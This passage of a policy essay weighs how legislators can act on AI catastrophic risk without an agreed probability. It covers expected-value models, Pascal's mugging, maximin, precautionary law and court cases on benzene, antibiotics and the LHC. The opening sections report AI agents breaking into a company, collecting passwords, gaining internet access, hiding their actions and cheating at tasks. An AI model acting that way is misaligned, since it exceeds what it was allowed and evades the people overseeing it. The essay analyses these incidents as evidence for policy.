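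GPT-5.6 Sol failed AISI's simulation every time. OpenAI describes the main model in the July incident as comparable in scale to Sol, yet many agents of roughly that size, working for days and sharing what they learned, got into a real company's systems. The comparison is loose because the targets were different, but it should worry anyone who relies on tests of single models.

In August, Stokel-Walker reported another case besides the one in July, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. A British safety evaluation had found that agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took unauthorised actions online.

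### Stopping the work

OpenAI paused some of its training in August while it strengthened its security, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Then another research model gained limited internet access. The company stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It says its most advanced training now runs without a live internet connection, and it has begun to require written safety arguments.

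The September pause counts against the bleakest version of the fourth step, in which competition makes it impossible for a developer to stop. OpenAI stopped even though doing so had real drawbacks. But this was an easy test, because the model had gained only limited access and the pause lasted 11 days. Worryingly, the company also had to stop again within weeks of describing its repairs.

### A hazard without a probability

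Defenders of precautionary law can now argue that the hazard is real without estimating p(doom), the probability of an AI catastrophe. Agents have broken into a company without being told to, and models can get through a hardened network for the price of a cheap flight. OpenAI calls the July incident a "warning shot". The company has reasons to present its own failure as a lesson for the world, but its account includes too much embarrassing detail to be only advertising.

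Critics can accept all of this evidence and still rightly say that none of it gives a probability of extinction. AISI's models attacked a simulation because testers told them to, Gray Swan's agents cheated at small tasks, OpenAI regained control of its agents, and nobody died. The harms, such as stolen passwords and deleted files, are familiar and have familiar remedies. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after AISI published its results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now. The Centre might have said the same about any powerful new tool for criminals. Much of OpenAI's list of repairs is also ordinary security work, including better isolation, better logs and clearer rules about who can stop a run.

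The critics' conclusion that recorded harms call only for ordinary security rules is weaker. Hugging Face could have had better defences, but the trouble began inside OpenAI, with a model that was not for sale. Rules that apply when a product reaches customers would not have covered it. To catch it in May, a rule would have had to cover a developer's internal tests and specify who must act on a warning. Some of OpenAI's other fixes, such as training models to give up on impossible tasks and to distrust instructions from other agents, also have no real equivalent in ordinary security. A legislator could require this kind of work without taking a view on extinction risk, so the critics' reading of the evidence supports more law than many of them want.

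### Why nobody can extrapolate from the incidents

METR, one of the groups that investigated the July incident, lists 44 cases in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* in which agents clearly went against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and took steps to hide something. A longer list next year would not by itself show that such incidents were becoming more common, because METR adds cases as it finds them and its staff might only have kept looking.

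*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, by Reward Hacking in the Wild, gathers a much larger collection of 3,607 complaints from public posts. Nobody has verified them, and a language model sorted them into categories. Nearly four-fifths describe negligible or minor harm, and only 121, or 3.4%, describe irreversible or critical harm. People are more likely to post about a lost database than about a misnamed file, so 3.4% can't be taken as the share of agents' mistakes that are severe. Neither collection includes the number of tasks that agents completed without trouble, so neither can be used to calculate how often agents fail.

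Even if someone solved these problems and established that agents cause severe harm once in every million tasks, the figure would describe only the agents of 2026 in the places where people used them that year. Different training can change it greatly, as the gap between Google's 8.0% and 62.8% suggests, and so can different surroundings. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A tester who had measured only isolated agents would have underestimated the rate among those with a cheating neighbour by a factor of about twenty, even though the models were the same.

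People also react to incidents. OpenAI changed its security and training after the July incident, so that exact failure is now less likely. But agents with more freedom and harder tasks may fail in ways no one has listed yet.

The deeper problem is that a takeover is a different kind of event from recorded incidents such as deleted files, however many of those accumulate. We also can't learn much from the fact that no takeover has happened. Statisticians have a rule of thumb that if something has not happened in *n* independent trials, its chance in each trial is probably below 3/*n*. If agents had completed a billion tasks without a takeover, the rule would put the chance below three in a billion per task. But the rule applies only if the next trial is like the earlier ones. An agent too weak to take over will not do so whether its goals are good or bad, so we can't infer from a billion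 tasks by weak agents what a strong one would do.

A steep rise in incidents would show that agents were causing more trouble or that more people were using them. It would not help anyone estimate the risk of extinction, whether or not they are alarmed about AI.

### The evidence dilemma

The broadest official assessment of the evidence is the *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs and more than 100 experts help write. In the second edition, published in February 2026, the experts concluded that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed to escape human control but were improving in relevant ways, such as working for longer without help. They also found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which makes good test results harder to trust. They disagreed about how likely a loss of control was.

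The report describes an *evidence dilemma*. AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments that act before they have enough evidence may impose rules that don't work and are hard to remove, but if they wait for proof, the harm may happen before they act.

TechInformed summarised the report's February finding on hacking in the headline *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans*. By April a model had completed AISI's simulated attack on a weakly defended company. In July OpenAI's agents broke into a real company, and by December two models had got through a hardened network in every completed run. AISI's test had no defenders on duty, so it doesn't prove that models can reliably attack well-guarded organisations. But a government that had treated the February finding as settled would have had to reconsider within a few months.

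Waiting to regulate AI hacking has therefore become hard to defend, because much of the evidence that governments might have waited for now exists. Comparable evidence doesn't exist for an AI takeover, and the most informative test would require a system capable of carrying one out. But acting early also has risks. A law drafted in February 2026 might reasonably have assumed that every serious AI cyberattack has a human attacker behind it, and made that person's intention the test of whether anyone had broken the rules. Authorities could not have charged anyone under that law for the attack on Hugging Face five months later.

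## How to decide when the probability is small or unknown

A legislator who studies the incidents of 2026 will learn that AI agents are a hazard, but not how likely they are to cause a catastrophe. She still has to vote on a bill. Economists usually make such a choice by estimating the probability and calculating the expected value of each option. Philosophers and lawyers have proposed other rules for people who have no estimate of the probability.

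### What removing a risk is worth

The *expected value* of a choice is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A coin toss that pays $10 for heads and nothing for tails has an expected value of $5. To apply this to deaths, economists need to put a price on them, and American government agencies use about $10 million per *statistical life*. The figure reflects what people accept for small risks, though hardly anyone would sell their life for that amount. If 100,000 workers each want an extra $100 to do a job that will probably kill one of them, they are together asking $10 million for one death.

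The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses this price to work out what it is worth paying to make AI safer. Removing a 1% risk of death is worth

0.01 × $10,000,000 = $100,000

to each person, which is more than the average American produces in a year. Removing a one-in-a-million risk is worth

0.000001 × $10,000,000 = $10.

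For the roughly 340 million people in the United States, that comes to $34 trillion in the first case and $3.4 billion in the second. The method is the same in both cases, so the answer depends on the disputed probability. The outside reviewers of Carlsmith's six-step argument put the total risk between 0.00002% and more than 77%, so removing it would be worth between $2 a person and more than $7.7 million a person.

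The simple calculation has a real flaw, because few people have $7.7 million. A price based on small risks doesn't carry over to large ones, since people can't give up more than they own. Jones's full model accounts for this by making each further sacrifice hurt more than the last. In its main version, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and the country has ten years to reduce that risk. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy in this version is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. This counts only the interests of people alive now. If they also care about one future generation of the same size, the best level of spending rises to 29.5% of GDP.

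Jones defends these enormous sums by comparison with COVID-19. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP while people avoided a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. Jones admits that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount.

If the initial risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, the best level of spending in the model is zero, because even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones also ran the model ten million times with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs. These runs don't resolve the uncertainty about the risk, because Jones assumed it was equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 2%, which averages 1%. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% covers the whole period to 2100. If a quarter of that risk fell within the next ten years, the best level of spending in the main version of the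 model would be zero. Nobody has measured how much the spending would reduce the risk, either.

### How much danger to accept for growth

Paying for safety makes sense if AI is coming anyway, but Jones had already asked whether to use it at all in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in a journal in 2024). Suppose AI makes everyone's consumption grow by 10% a year, but also has a probability δ of killing everyone in each year of use. Jones values a year of an average American's life at about six times what that person consumes in a year. Another year of AI therefore brings a gain of 10% of consumption and an expected loss of 6δ. If δ is 1%, the expected loss is 6% and people should keep using AI, but if δ is 2%, the loss is 12% and they should switch it off at once.

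Even in the first case they should stop eventually, because richer people have more to lose by dying and less to gain from another dollar. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon that happens depends on how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. Economists often assume *logarithmic utility*, in which every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. On that assumption, people should use the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the value of an extra dollar falls somewhat faster (a "risk aversion" of 2 instead of 1), they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%.

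Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, apply similar reasoning to several scenarios in which an AI has taken over. It might look after people forever, kill them at once, or treat them well at first and kill them later. They ask what a benevolent planner would choose if AI raised growth to 30% a year. With a risk aversion of 1.5 and future well-being counting for 3% less each year, the planner accepts a chance of immediate extinction only if it is below 0.28%. The planner would also accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. The two results are equivalent because, at that discount rate, everything after the 196th year makes up about 0.28% of the total.

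The threshold is extremely sensitive to risk aversion. The planner would accept up to a 45% chance of immediate extinction with logarithmic utility (a risk aversion of 1), but only about a one in 87,000 chance with a risk aversion of 2. Growiec and Prettner consider these settings reasonable enough to test, though they think a value above 1 fits the evidence on people's behaviour better.

The 0.28% also depends on an assumption about how far people today are above subsistence, the level of consumption at which life has no value in this model. The published thresholds imply that people consume about 47,000 times that level, which puts them so close to the model's maximum well-being that even very large growth adds little. If they consumed only 100 times subsistence, which would put subsistence at about $1.50 a day for an average American, the same formula would give an acceptable risk of about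 6%.

Growiec and Prettner also conclude that even Yann LeCun's low estimate would justify giving up at least 10% of consumption every year. This is misleading because the calculation assumes that AI has already taken over, and that it then has a 1% chance of being misaligned from the start and a 1% chance of turning lethal after 50 years. LeCun's published estimate of the total risk is below 0.01%, and in the example Growiec and Prettner constructed to match it, a takeover is itself very unlikely. Someone who agrees with LeCun would therefore have no reason to give up that much consumption today.

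Jones also questions his own model's assumption that a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of one person in ten. Each person faces the same risk in both cases. But in the second, nine-tenths of humanity survives and can have children, and many people would think this matters a great deal.

### Pascal's wager and the mugger

If an outcome has infinite value, its probability doesn't matter as long as it is above zero. Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that a person should try to believe in God, because they lose little by believing if God doesn't exist and gain infinite happiness if he does. Any positive probability times infinity is infinity, so even a one-in-a-billion chance of heaven outweighs every earthly pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* (2008) describes the argument as almost the first use of decision theory.

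The usual objection is that Pascal considered only one god. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mentions a perverse god who punishes people for making the wager and rewards those who don't. If there is also a tiny probability that this god exists, both choices offer a chance of infinite reward, and comparing their expected values doesn't favor either.

Yudkowsky invented a version of Pascal's wager without infinities in 2007 and called it "Pascal's mugging". *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) turned it into a dialogue. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises him an enormous reward the next day. Pascal is almost certain that the man is lying, but he has agreed that 2,000 happy days are twice as good as 1,000, and so on without limit. The mugger can therefore outweigh Pascal's doubt, however strong, by promising more days. If Pascal puts the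 chance that the mugger is honest at one in a quadrillion, the mugger can offer a thousand quadrillion happy days, which gives Pascal an expected gain of a thousand days.

In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a free pint. He relies on the vast number of people who may live in the future and the tiny chance that a small act today will affect whether they do, so he does not need magical powers.

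Critics say warnings about AI use the same trick. The novelist and internet activist Cory Doctorow shared a stage with Yoshua Bengio in Montreal in April 2026. In *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026), on his blog Pluralistic, Doctorow recalls that Bengio repeatedly called it wildly irresponsible not to guard against the mere possibility of superhuman AI. Doctorow asks about this wager, "how do you know when you've lost?" He writes that people have already spent $1.4 trillion on building such a machine and could spend any amount more without proving that it can't exist.

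That is a good question for investors. But the $1.4 trillion was spent on building AI, whereas Bengio wants people to pay for protection against it, and a legislature can give a protective law an end date. Doctorow ends by offering to help build the open and publicly accountable technology Bengio wants, because he thinks people need it now as a defence against large corporations. The two could therefore support the same policy without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is.

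Defenders reply that the risk is too large for the comparison to Pascal's wager to work. In 80,000 Hours' *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026), Bengio says that even a 1% chance of something terrible is unacceptable to him. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* points out that roughly 1% of Americans are in prison, and that people reason about such numbers all the time. If a library gives away ice cream one day a week and you have forgotten which day, the chance of finding some when you go to look isn't infinitesimal. The essay does reject arguments for acting on a one-in-a-sextillion chance of helping septillions of future beings.

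This answers the charge against anyone who sincerely believes the risk is 1% or 10%, a range that includes many of the answers in surveys of AI researchers. But it doesn't make the estimates more reliable. The essay's own estimate of "maybe 1%" is a guess made by imagining having to answer at gunpoint. Such a guess could be far too high, like the 5% that titotal's Ed gave for a giant eruption at Yellowstone, in which case the true risk might be tiny.

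The reply also fails to address two stronger versions of the criticism. A commenter on the essay observed that the suspect probability is often that of a future with septillions of people, not that of extinction. If extinction is likely soon, such a future is less likely, which makes an argument that depends on it more like Pascal's. The second is that a legislator should care about how much a law would lower the risk. The size of a 10% risk wouldn't justify a bill that reduced it by one part in a quintillion.

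Enormous stakes can also be used to argue for taking the risk. Jones considered an AI that would make everyone infinitely rich if it didn't kill them. In the model, logarithmic utility justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and prefers to assume that well-being has an upper limit. Even infinite wealth then justifies a risk of only about 7% if risk aversion is 2, or 2.6% if it is 3. Advocates of faster AI development who appeal to unlimited abundance are therefore as open to the charge of Pascalian reasoning as people who appeal to unlimited future generations.

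### Ignoring very small probabilities

A simple way to refuse the mugger is to treat every probability below some threshold as zero. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon proposed one in 10,000, about the chance that a man of 56 would die within a day, which men of that age don't normally worry about. Under his threshold, LeCun's estimate of the danger from AI would count as zero, but the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% would not.

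It would also set aside many ordinary precautions. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* notes that people routinely insure and protect themselves against one-in-a-million risks, and nobody finds this paradoxical. It does seem absurd to treat a 10⁻²⁰ chance of saving 10⁴⁰ lives as if it were the certainty of saving 10²⁰. So a sensible threshold would have to be far lower than Buffon's.

Any threshold for ignoring small risks produces odd results. Suppose a regulator ignores risks below one in a million, and each of 1,000 laboratories has a one-in-two-million chance of releasing a deadly virus this year. The regulator would leave every laboratory alone, although the chance of a release from at least one of them is about one in 2,000. A company could exploit this by seeking approval for one AI training run at a time. The rule also ignores a risk of 0.99 in a million but fully counts one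 of 1.01 in a million, although nobody can measure the difference.

A threshold is even harder to use when the probability is unknown. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) discusses this problem for a different question, whether to protect AI systems that might be able to suffer. Under the precautionary principle, as the paper describes it, people should take fairly cheap protective measures once the probability of suffering is high enough. But people who can't tell whether a system meets that threshold can't apply the principle with confidence.

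Having no threshold is uncomfortable too, because anyone can think of another unlikely disaster. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) considers whether some theory underlying quantum physics might give machines major advantages in computing and learning. It argues that the idea would deserve research even if it were a thousand times less likely than the paper supposes, unless Pascal's mugging means we should heavily discount such ideas. That is a major exception, and no generally accepted theory settles whether it applies.

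### Choosing by the worst outcome

*Maximin* is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It needs no probabilities, which is its attraction and also its weakness. The economist John Harsanyi gave the example of a New Yorker with two job offers, a dull, badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago. The plane to Chicago might crash, so a strict follower of maximin takes the dull job, however safe flying is. (He would have to forget that he could also die on the way to work in New York.)

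The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore restricts the rule. In a 2006 article on the precautionary principle, he took three conditions for using maximin from John Rawls and added a fourth:

1. The people choosing have no reliable probabilities, or good reason to distrust the ones they have.
2. They care relatively little about any gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could lead to outcomes that they can't accept.
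4. The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no estimate of the probability of extinction by AI deserves trust, then the first condition for maximin is met. Their criticism therefore removes an objection to maximin rather than a reason for precaution. Almost everyone would also grant the third condition, since extinction is unacceptable if any outcome is.

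The fourth condition stops people from using the rule against alien invasions or perverse gods, but applying the condition requires them to judge whether a danger is realistic without saying how probable it is. A danger can count as realistic if people can examine its mechanism and have evidence for parts of it, as they do with smoke in the stratosphere in the case of nuclear winter. OpenAI's agents collected passwords nobody had told them to collect, which is some evidence for a loss of control over AI. It is not evidence for the later steps, in which a stronger system defeats every attempt to stop it, so a critic may reasonably say that the whole scenario has not yet passed the test.

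A halt to AI development is least likely to meet the second condition, that people care little about the gains they would give up. Someone who is comfortable and healthy may care little about becoming richer, but a person with an incurable disease may care about almost nothing except what a more capable AI could discover.

Maximin also gives no reason to prefer a law that halves the risk of extinction over no law at all, because extinction is the worst outcome either way and the rule ignores how likely it is. Maximin supports a measure only if it rules out extinction altogether. A halt might do so if everyone obeyed it, but a secret project in one country would make extinction possible again.

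### Sunstein's rule for catastrophes

Cass Sunstein, a law professor who later ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, is best known in this debate as a critic of the precautionary principle. But in the mid-2000s he proposed a narrower version, the *catastrophic harm precautionary principle*, which allows regulators to take special measures against a catastrophe even if they can't say how likely it is.

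Sunstein built the principle up in stages. Under the most modest version, regulators should take the expected value of unlikely catastrophes seriously, because people tend to ignore dangers they have never seen. A stronger version lets regulators pay extra for safety, as homeowners do when they buy fire insurance for more than the average loss. When regulators can't assign probabilities, they may sometimes aim to eliminate the worst case, as in maximin. At every stage they must consider what the precaution costs, whether a cheaper one would do, and whether the precaution itself creates catastrophic risks.

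This is more usable than maximin because it can favour a law that only reduces a risk. It is also vaguer, because two regulators could both follow it and still disagree about how much extra to pay. The less they know about the probability, the less guidance it gives them.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the more familiar international form of the precautionary principle. It argues that the existential threat from AI could in theory call for precautionary regulation because scientists haven't settled how dangerous AI is, and it accuses opponents of using that uncertainty as an excuse to do nothing. The accusation is fair against anyone who demands proof before accepting any rule. But a legislator can't work out which rule to pass, or how much to spend on it, from a principle that only forbids using uncertainty as an excuse for delay.

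### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman found that ignorance can make a danger look worse. His 2009 article on climate change presented what he called a *dismal theorem* about probability distributions with a *fat tail*, in which the probability of extreme outcomes falls only slowly as they get worse.

A simplified example shows the idea. Suppose there is a one-in-two chance of a loss of 2, a one-in-four chance of a loss of 4, a one-in-eight chance of a loss of 8, and so on without end. The expected loss is

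½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which is infinite. If each loss were only a tenth as likely as the one before, starting at one in ten, the sum would be 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 + …, or just 0.25. The worst losses are very unlikely in both cases, but in the first their size keeps pace with their rarity.

Weitzman argued that climate scientists have too little data on extreme warming to rule out a fat tail. He also used a common assumption in economics, that the harm of losing another dollar grows without limit as people approach having nothing. Together, these imply that people should give up almost any amount today for a little more protection against the worst cases, though Weitzman did not think they should literally do so. He concluded that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can seem more precise than it is, because the result may depend mostly on how the economist treats disasters about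 which almost nothing is known.

William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate economics, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Societies don't act as if the second condition were true, or they would give up nearly everything to remove a minute chance of an asteroid impact. Nordhaus also stressed that people can learn and change course as a danger develops, at least if it develops slowly enough.

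Nordhaus's reply works well for the extinction of people now alive, because that loss is finite. Even at the American price per life, losing all 8.2 billion of them comes to $82 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million chance of that is an expected loss of $82 billion, and a one-in-a-billion chance is $82 million, so we still need the probability to value the risk.

The ceiling disappears if we also count every generation that might live over millions of years. *Longtermists*, who hold that protecting the far future is among the most important things people can do, often argue this way. Shulman and Thornley, in a chapter subtitled *Longtermism's Limited Role*, warn that this argument would justify imposing extreme costs on the present generation. They conclude that a democratic government can't base its policy on the argument, and doesn't need to, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports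 spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Jones's results show that their claim about cost-benefit analysis is right if the risk is around 1% and the spending works, but may be wrong if the risk is 0.1%.

Part of Weitzman's point still applies to AI. A legislator who guessed a 0.1% chance of catastrophe and learns that it could as easily be 5% has more reason to worry than before, although people sometimes take a lack of evidence as a reason to relax.

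### Danger on both sides

Sunstein's main objection to the precautionary principle, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), is that its strong form forbids everything. If people must avoid anything that might cause serious harm, they can't build advanced AI, because it might escape their control. But they can't refuse to build it either, because it might have designed a vaccine that would stop the next pandemic. A halt in one country might also give the lead to a government that cares less about safety. People who think the principle gives a clear answer have usually considered only one of these dangers.

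The philosopher Martin Peterson reached a similar conclusion more formally in 2006, when he proved that no version of the precautionary principle for decisions about fatal outcomes can satisfy a short list of requirements that seem reasonable for any rational choice. One requirement is, roughly, that a small enough change in the risk of death can be balanced by a change in something else. Always choosing the option less likely to be fatal violates this requirement, because it would mean giving up every other good to lower the risk by one part in a trillion.

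A defender can reject that requirement and say that extinction is too bad to trade against anything, but this again means giving up everything for one part in a trillion. Peterson later suggested that precaution may do better as a guide to belief than to action. A doctor may sensibly treat an untested drug as harmful until there is evidence that it is safe, because mistaking a harmful drug for a safe one is worse than the reverse. But the doctor must still decide what to do for a patient who will die without the drug.

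Delay can mean lost lives as well as lost money. Jones reran his model assuming that AI would halve the ordinary death rate as well as raise growth to 10% a year. With a risk aversion of 2, the largest acceptable chance of extinction rose from 4.9% to 29%. With a risk aversion of 3, it rose from 1.9% to 26.5%. The increase is large because people value extra money less as they get richer, whereas they can weigh extra years of life directly against the years that extinction would take away.

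As a rough calculation, suppose AI would halve the number of people who die each year, which is about 60 million. A one-year pause would then lead to 30 million more deaths, or about 0.37% of everyone alive. To prevent more deaths than it causes, the pause would have to lower the total risk of extinction by more than 0.37 percentage points, and merely postponing the danger by a year would not count. The true threshold is probably lower, because many of those who die are old and would lose fewer years of life than the average victim of an extinction. New medicines also take years to reach people, as Pinker's point about clinical trials implies.

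Jones compares using AI now with never using it, and acknowledges that this leaves out the option of waiting until it is safer. *'The AI Dilemma'* extends the model to include a possible pause for safety work and economic growth without advanced AI. Including that growth weakens the case for accepting a high risk, because people who can become richer anyway have less reason to take it.

Preventing other catastrophes takes money and attention too. The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in 2015 that a government can't decide about each one separately. Suppose a country faces six dangers, and removing any one of them would be worth 20% of its income. Each programme seems worth funding when considered alone, but together they would cost 120% of the country's income. Each programme it pays for leaves people poorer and makes the next sacrifice harder, so it can be right to prevent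 some catastrophes and accept the risk of others, even if each is worth preventing on its own. If just two other threats justified as much spending as AI does in Jones's main case, the three would take 47% of GDP. This objection is weak against measures that cost almost nothing.

### A reporting duty and a halt

Precautionary laws can range from mild to very restrictive. A mild one would require developers to tell the government promptly when an AI agent escapes from a test or breaks into a system without permission. A very restrictive one would stop all work on more capable AI until someone shows that it is safe.

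Suppose the reporting duty costs American developers $100 million a year, the value of ten statistical lives. It is worth having if it lowers the average American's yearly risk of death by one in 34 million. If AI had a 1% chance of killing everyone this year, the duty would need to remove only one part in 340,000 of that risk. If the chance were one in a million, it would need to remove about 3%. A duty to tell the authorities about something like OpenAI's missed warnings in May might well do that. People whose estimates of the risk differ by a factor of 10,000 could therefore all vote for it.

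If the halt cost the United States $1 trillion a year, it would have to lower the yearly risk by about one in 3,400, or 0.03 percentage points, to break even. If the yearly risk were 1%, the halt would need to remove only about 3% of it. If the risk were one in a million, even a halt that removed all of it would cost about 300 times as much as it was worth. These figures leave out the lives that AI might save and the chance that another country would continue developing it, both of which count against the halt.

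The other rules give the following advice:

| Rule | Reporting duty | Halt |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected value** | Yes, unless the risk is minute or the reports are useless | Depends on the disputed probability |
| **Expected value, ignoring tiny probabilities** | Yes if the threshold applies to the whole risk; perhaps not if it applies to the small reduction | No if the whole risk is below the threshold; otherwise as above |
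| **Maximin** | No reason to prefer it, since extinction remains possible | Yes, but only if it rules out extinction and leads to nothing equally bad |
| **Maximin with Gardiner's conditions** | As for maximin | As for maximin, and only if people care little about what AI would bring |
| **Sunstein's catastrophic harm principle** | Yes | Perhaps, after comparing costs, cheaper measures and the dangers of halting |
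| **Strong precautionary principle** | No clear answer, since an escape remains possible | Forbids both halting and not halting |

Rules that ignore probability do surprisingly badly on the easy case. Maximin gives no reason to pass a cheap and useful law unless the law eliminates the risk. Expected value and Sunstein's principle both support the reporting duty without an exact probability. A legislator only has to believe that the risk isn't vanishingly small and that the reports would help a little.

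For the halt, the critics' doubts about the numbers matter much more. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a government owes people an explanation when it imposes heavy burdens on them, especially if some bear much more than others. Their example is a restriction on releasing AI models for anyone to download and change. Companies and researchers who depend on such models would lose a lot, and "some experts say 10%" is a poor reason to give them. One could equally ask what justifies the risk that everyone else bears while development continues, but that question doesn't supply a probability either.

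The reporting duty will also show whether agents are escaping more often or getting further each time, so a legislator who can't justify a halt today will have better evidence next year. Although the reports won't contain a probability of extinction, they could show whether developers notice an escape within hours or, as at OpenAI, after seven weeks, which affects whether people could correct a dangerous system in time.

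## How courts and regulators have treated hazards without an agreed probability

Governments have restricted several hazards before anyone agreed on their probability, and some of the affected companies went to court. These cases make it easy to test the stronger version of the no-law claim, that legislators cannot act against a danger nobody can quantify.

### Benzene and significant risk

Manufacturers use benzene to make solvents, detergents and pesticides. By the mid-1970s, studies had shown that workers who breathed high levels of benzene were more likely to get leukaemia. US law allowed workplace air to contain up to 10 parts of benzene per million (ppm). In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit to 1 ppm, although it had not found that exposure at 10 ppm had ever caused leukaemia. It presumed that no amount of a carcinogen is safe unless someone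 proves otherwise, and set the limit as low as it thought industry could manage.

The oil industry sued over a new limit on workers' exposure to benzene set by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), and the US Supreme Court struck the limit down by five votes to four in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of the five, reasoned that Congress had told OSHA to make workplaces safe, and that "safe" does not mean free of risk. Before making a rule, OSHA therefore had to find that workers faced a significant risk and that the rule would reduce it. The fifth justice, William Rehnquist, thought Congress had given OSHA too little guidance about how much safety to require.

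Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance that regularly breathing petrol vapour will be fatal. OSHA had to show that the risk was more likely than not to be significant, but it had "no duty to calculate the exact probability of harm". It could also err towards overprotection when interpreting the data, provided that reputable scientists supported its assumptions.

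Only three justices joined that part of the opinion. In a part that four joined, Stevens warned that the law might be unconstitutional if it let OSHA act without quantifying a risk well enough to call it significant "in an understandable way". This passage gives critics of AI legislation their strongest support, but it requires only a rough idea of the size of a risk, which is much less than an agreed probability.

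OSHA may have lost more because of its reasoning than its evidence. An industry witness had estimated that benzene would cause at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year working life, that is at most 15 deaths, or one worker in 2,000, half the risk in Stevens's petrol example. OSHA could have argued that this risk was significant, but it rejected the estimate and relied on its presumption. In 1987 it imposed the same 1 ppm limit, this time citing a calculation that a working lifetime at 10 ppm would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers. The court's demand for a finding had delayed the rule by nine years, during which workers could legally breathe ten times as much benzene.

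### Antibiotics in animal feed

European farmers used to add small doses of antibiotics to feed to make animals grow faster. One was virginiamycin, which only Pfizer made. Some scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant to it and spread to people, and that related drugs would then stop working against infections that little else could cure.

In December 1998 the Council of the European Union, where national ministers meet, banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics from animal feed. Nobody had shown that virginiamycin in feed had made anyone ill. The evidence included a Danish experiment in which bacteria passed antibiotic resistance to one another inside live rats. The EU's committee on animal nutrition had reviewed Denmark's case for a ban and advised that there was no immediate risk to public health.

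Pfizer asked the EU's courts to annul the ban and to suspend it until they ruled. The court's president refused the suspension in 1999. In a press release, the Court of Justice of the European Union explained that the risk could not "be ruled out" and that public health had to come before economic considerations. Almost any danger would meet that standard, and the judges who decided the case required more than that.

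In *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), the Court of First Instance upheld the ban. It ruled that EU institutions may act against an *uncertain* risk, meaning one that scientific evidence supports without settling whether it is real or how serious it is. They may not act against a *purely hypothetical* risk, which rests on what the judges called "mere conjecture", in a passage quoted in *Precautionary Principle*, a law-journal article on the case. The institutions must therefore carry out a scientific risk assessment before acting, but it need not produce conclusive evidence.

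The judges described the purpose of this assessment as finding the "degree of probability" of harm, but they accepted an assessment that gave no numerical probability. They also let the Council depart from its own committee's advice, provided it gave scientific reasons of comparable quality. They pointed out that scientific experts have no democratic mandate, so politicians must decide how much risk is acceptable. On the same day, in *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), they upheld the ban on another of the antibiotics, bacitracin zinc.

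The rat experiment shows how much evidence can be missing when a risk counts as uncertain. It supported one step toward human harm, that resistance can spread inside a living gut, but it did not show how often resistant bacteria would pass from a pig to a farmer, or whether anyone would die as a result.

### The end of the world in a German court

Unlike Pfizer and the oil companies, which wanted judges to remove a restriction, a German woman living in Zurich wanted them to impose one. She feared that the Large Hadron Collider, about 220 kilometres away near Geneva, would create black holes that could destroy the Earth, perhaps within five years. Germany is a member of CERN, which runs the collider, so she asked the courts to make the German government press for lower collision energies, at least until someone had disproved the danger by observation.

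The lower courts refused, and in February 2010 Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010), declined to hear her complaint. But the judges held that the greater the possible harm to life, the lower the probability at which the state has to act. Scientists must be able to "practically exclude" harm on an apocalyptic scale. If experts are discussing an intelligible way in which such harm could happen, or can't completely rule one out, the state must take suitable precautions and stop any activity of its own that creates the danger. Risks beyond such reasonable doubts are only "residual risks", which every citizen has to bear because large experiments would otherwise be impossible.

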